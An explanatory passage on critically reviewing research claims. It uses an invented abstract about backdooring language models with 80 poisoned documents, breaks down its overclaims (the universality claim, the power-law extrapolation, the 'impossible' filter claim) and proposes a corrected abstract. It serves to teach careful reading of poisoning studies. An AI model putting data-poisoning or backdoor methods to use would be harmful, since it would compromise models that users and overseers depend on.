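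Simple arithmetic is worth checking, even in careful work. *Chasing Shadows* reports 8 of 72 papers as 15.3%, but 8 is 11.1% and 15.3% would be 11 papers. Checking only the final manuscript has limits, however, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026), which reports that the researchers found integrity defects in 114 of 135 papers written by AI.

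Suppose a reviewer receives this invented abstract:

> Eighty poisoned documents are enough to backdoor any language model, whatever its size. We tested six open models from two families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Attack success follows a power law in the number of documents (R² = 0.99). Our filter makes the attack impossible.

The first sentence claims both a universal constant and invariance. In the paper's results, 80 documents gave an ASR of 91% to 96% on five models but 62% on the sixth. If a working backdoor needs an ASR of at least 90%, the sixth model is a counterexample to "any". Results from six models in two families are also weak evidence about other families.

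The power law comes from tests with 20, 40 and 80 documents, where the average attack success rate (ASR) was 22%, 44% and 88%. It fits these results almost perfectly, but it predicts an impossible ASR of 176% at 160 documents. A reviewer can find this by doubling the 88% result, and can then ask the authors to report a rise over the tested range instead of a power law.

The last sentence states a general bound without a proof. With the filter in place, the attack failed on all 300 test prompts, which gives an upper limit of about 1% on the success rate of that attack against that model. The experiments did not include an attack designed to get past the filter.

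The reviewer could accept the experiments as they stand and ask for this abstract instead:

With 80 poisoned documents, the backdoor attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in five of six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and 62% of the time in the sixth. The average success rate rose from 22% with 20 documents to 88% with 80. With our filter, the attack failed on all 300 test prompts. We did not test attacks designed to evade the filter.
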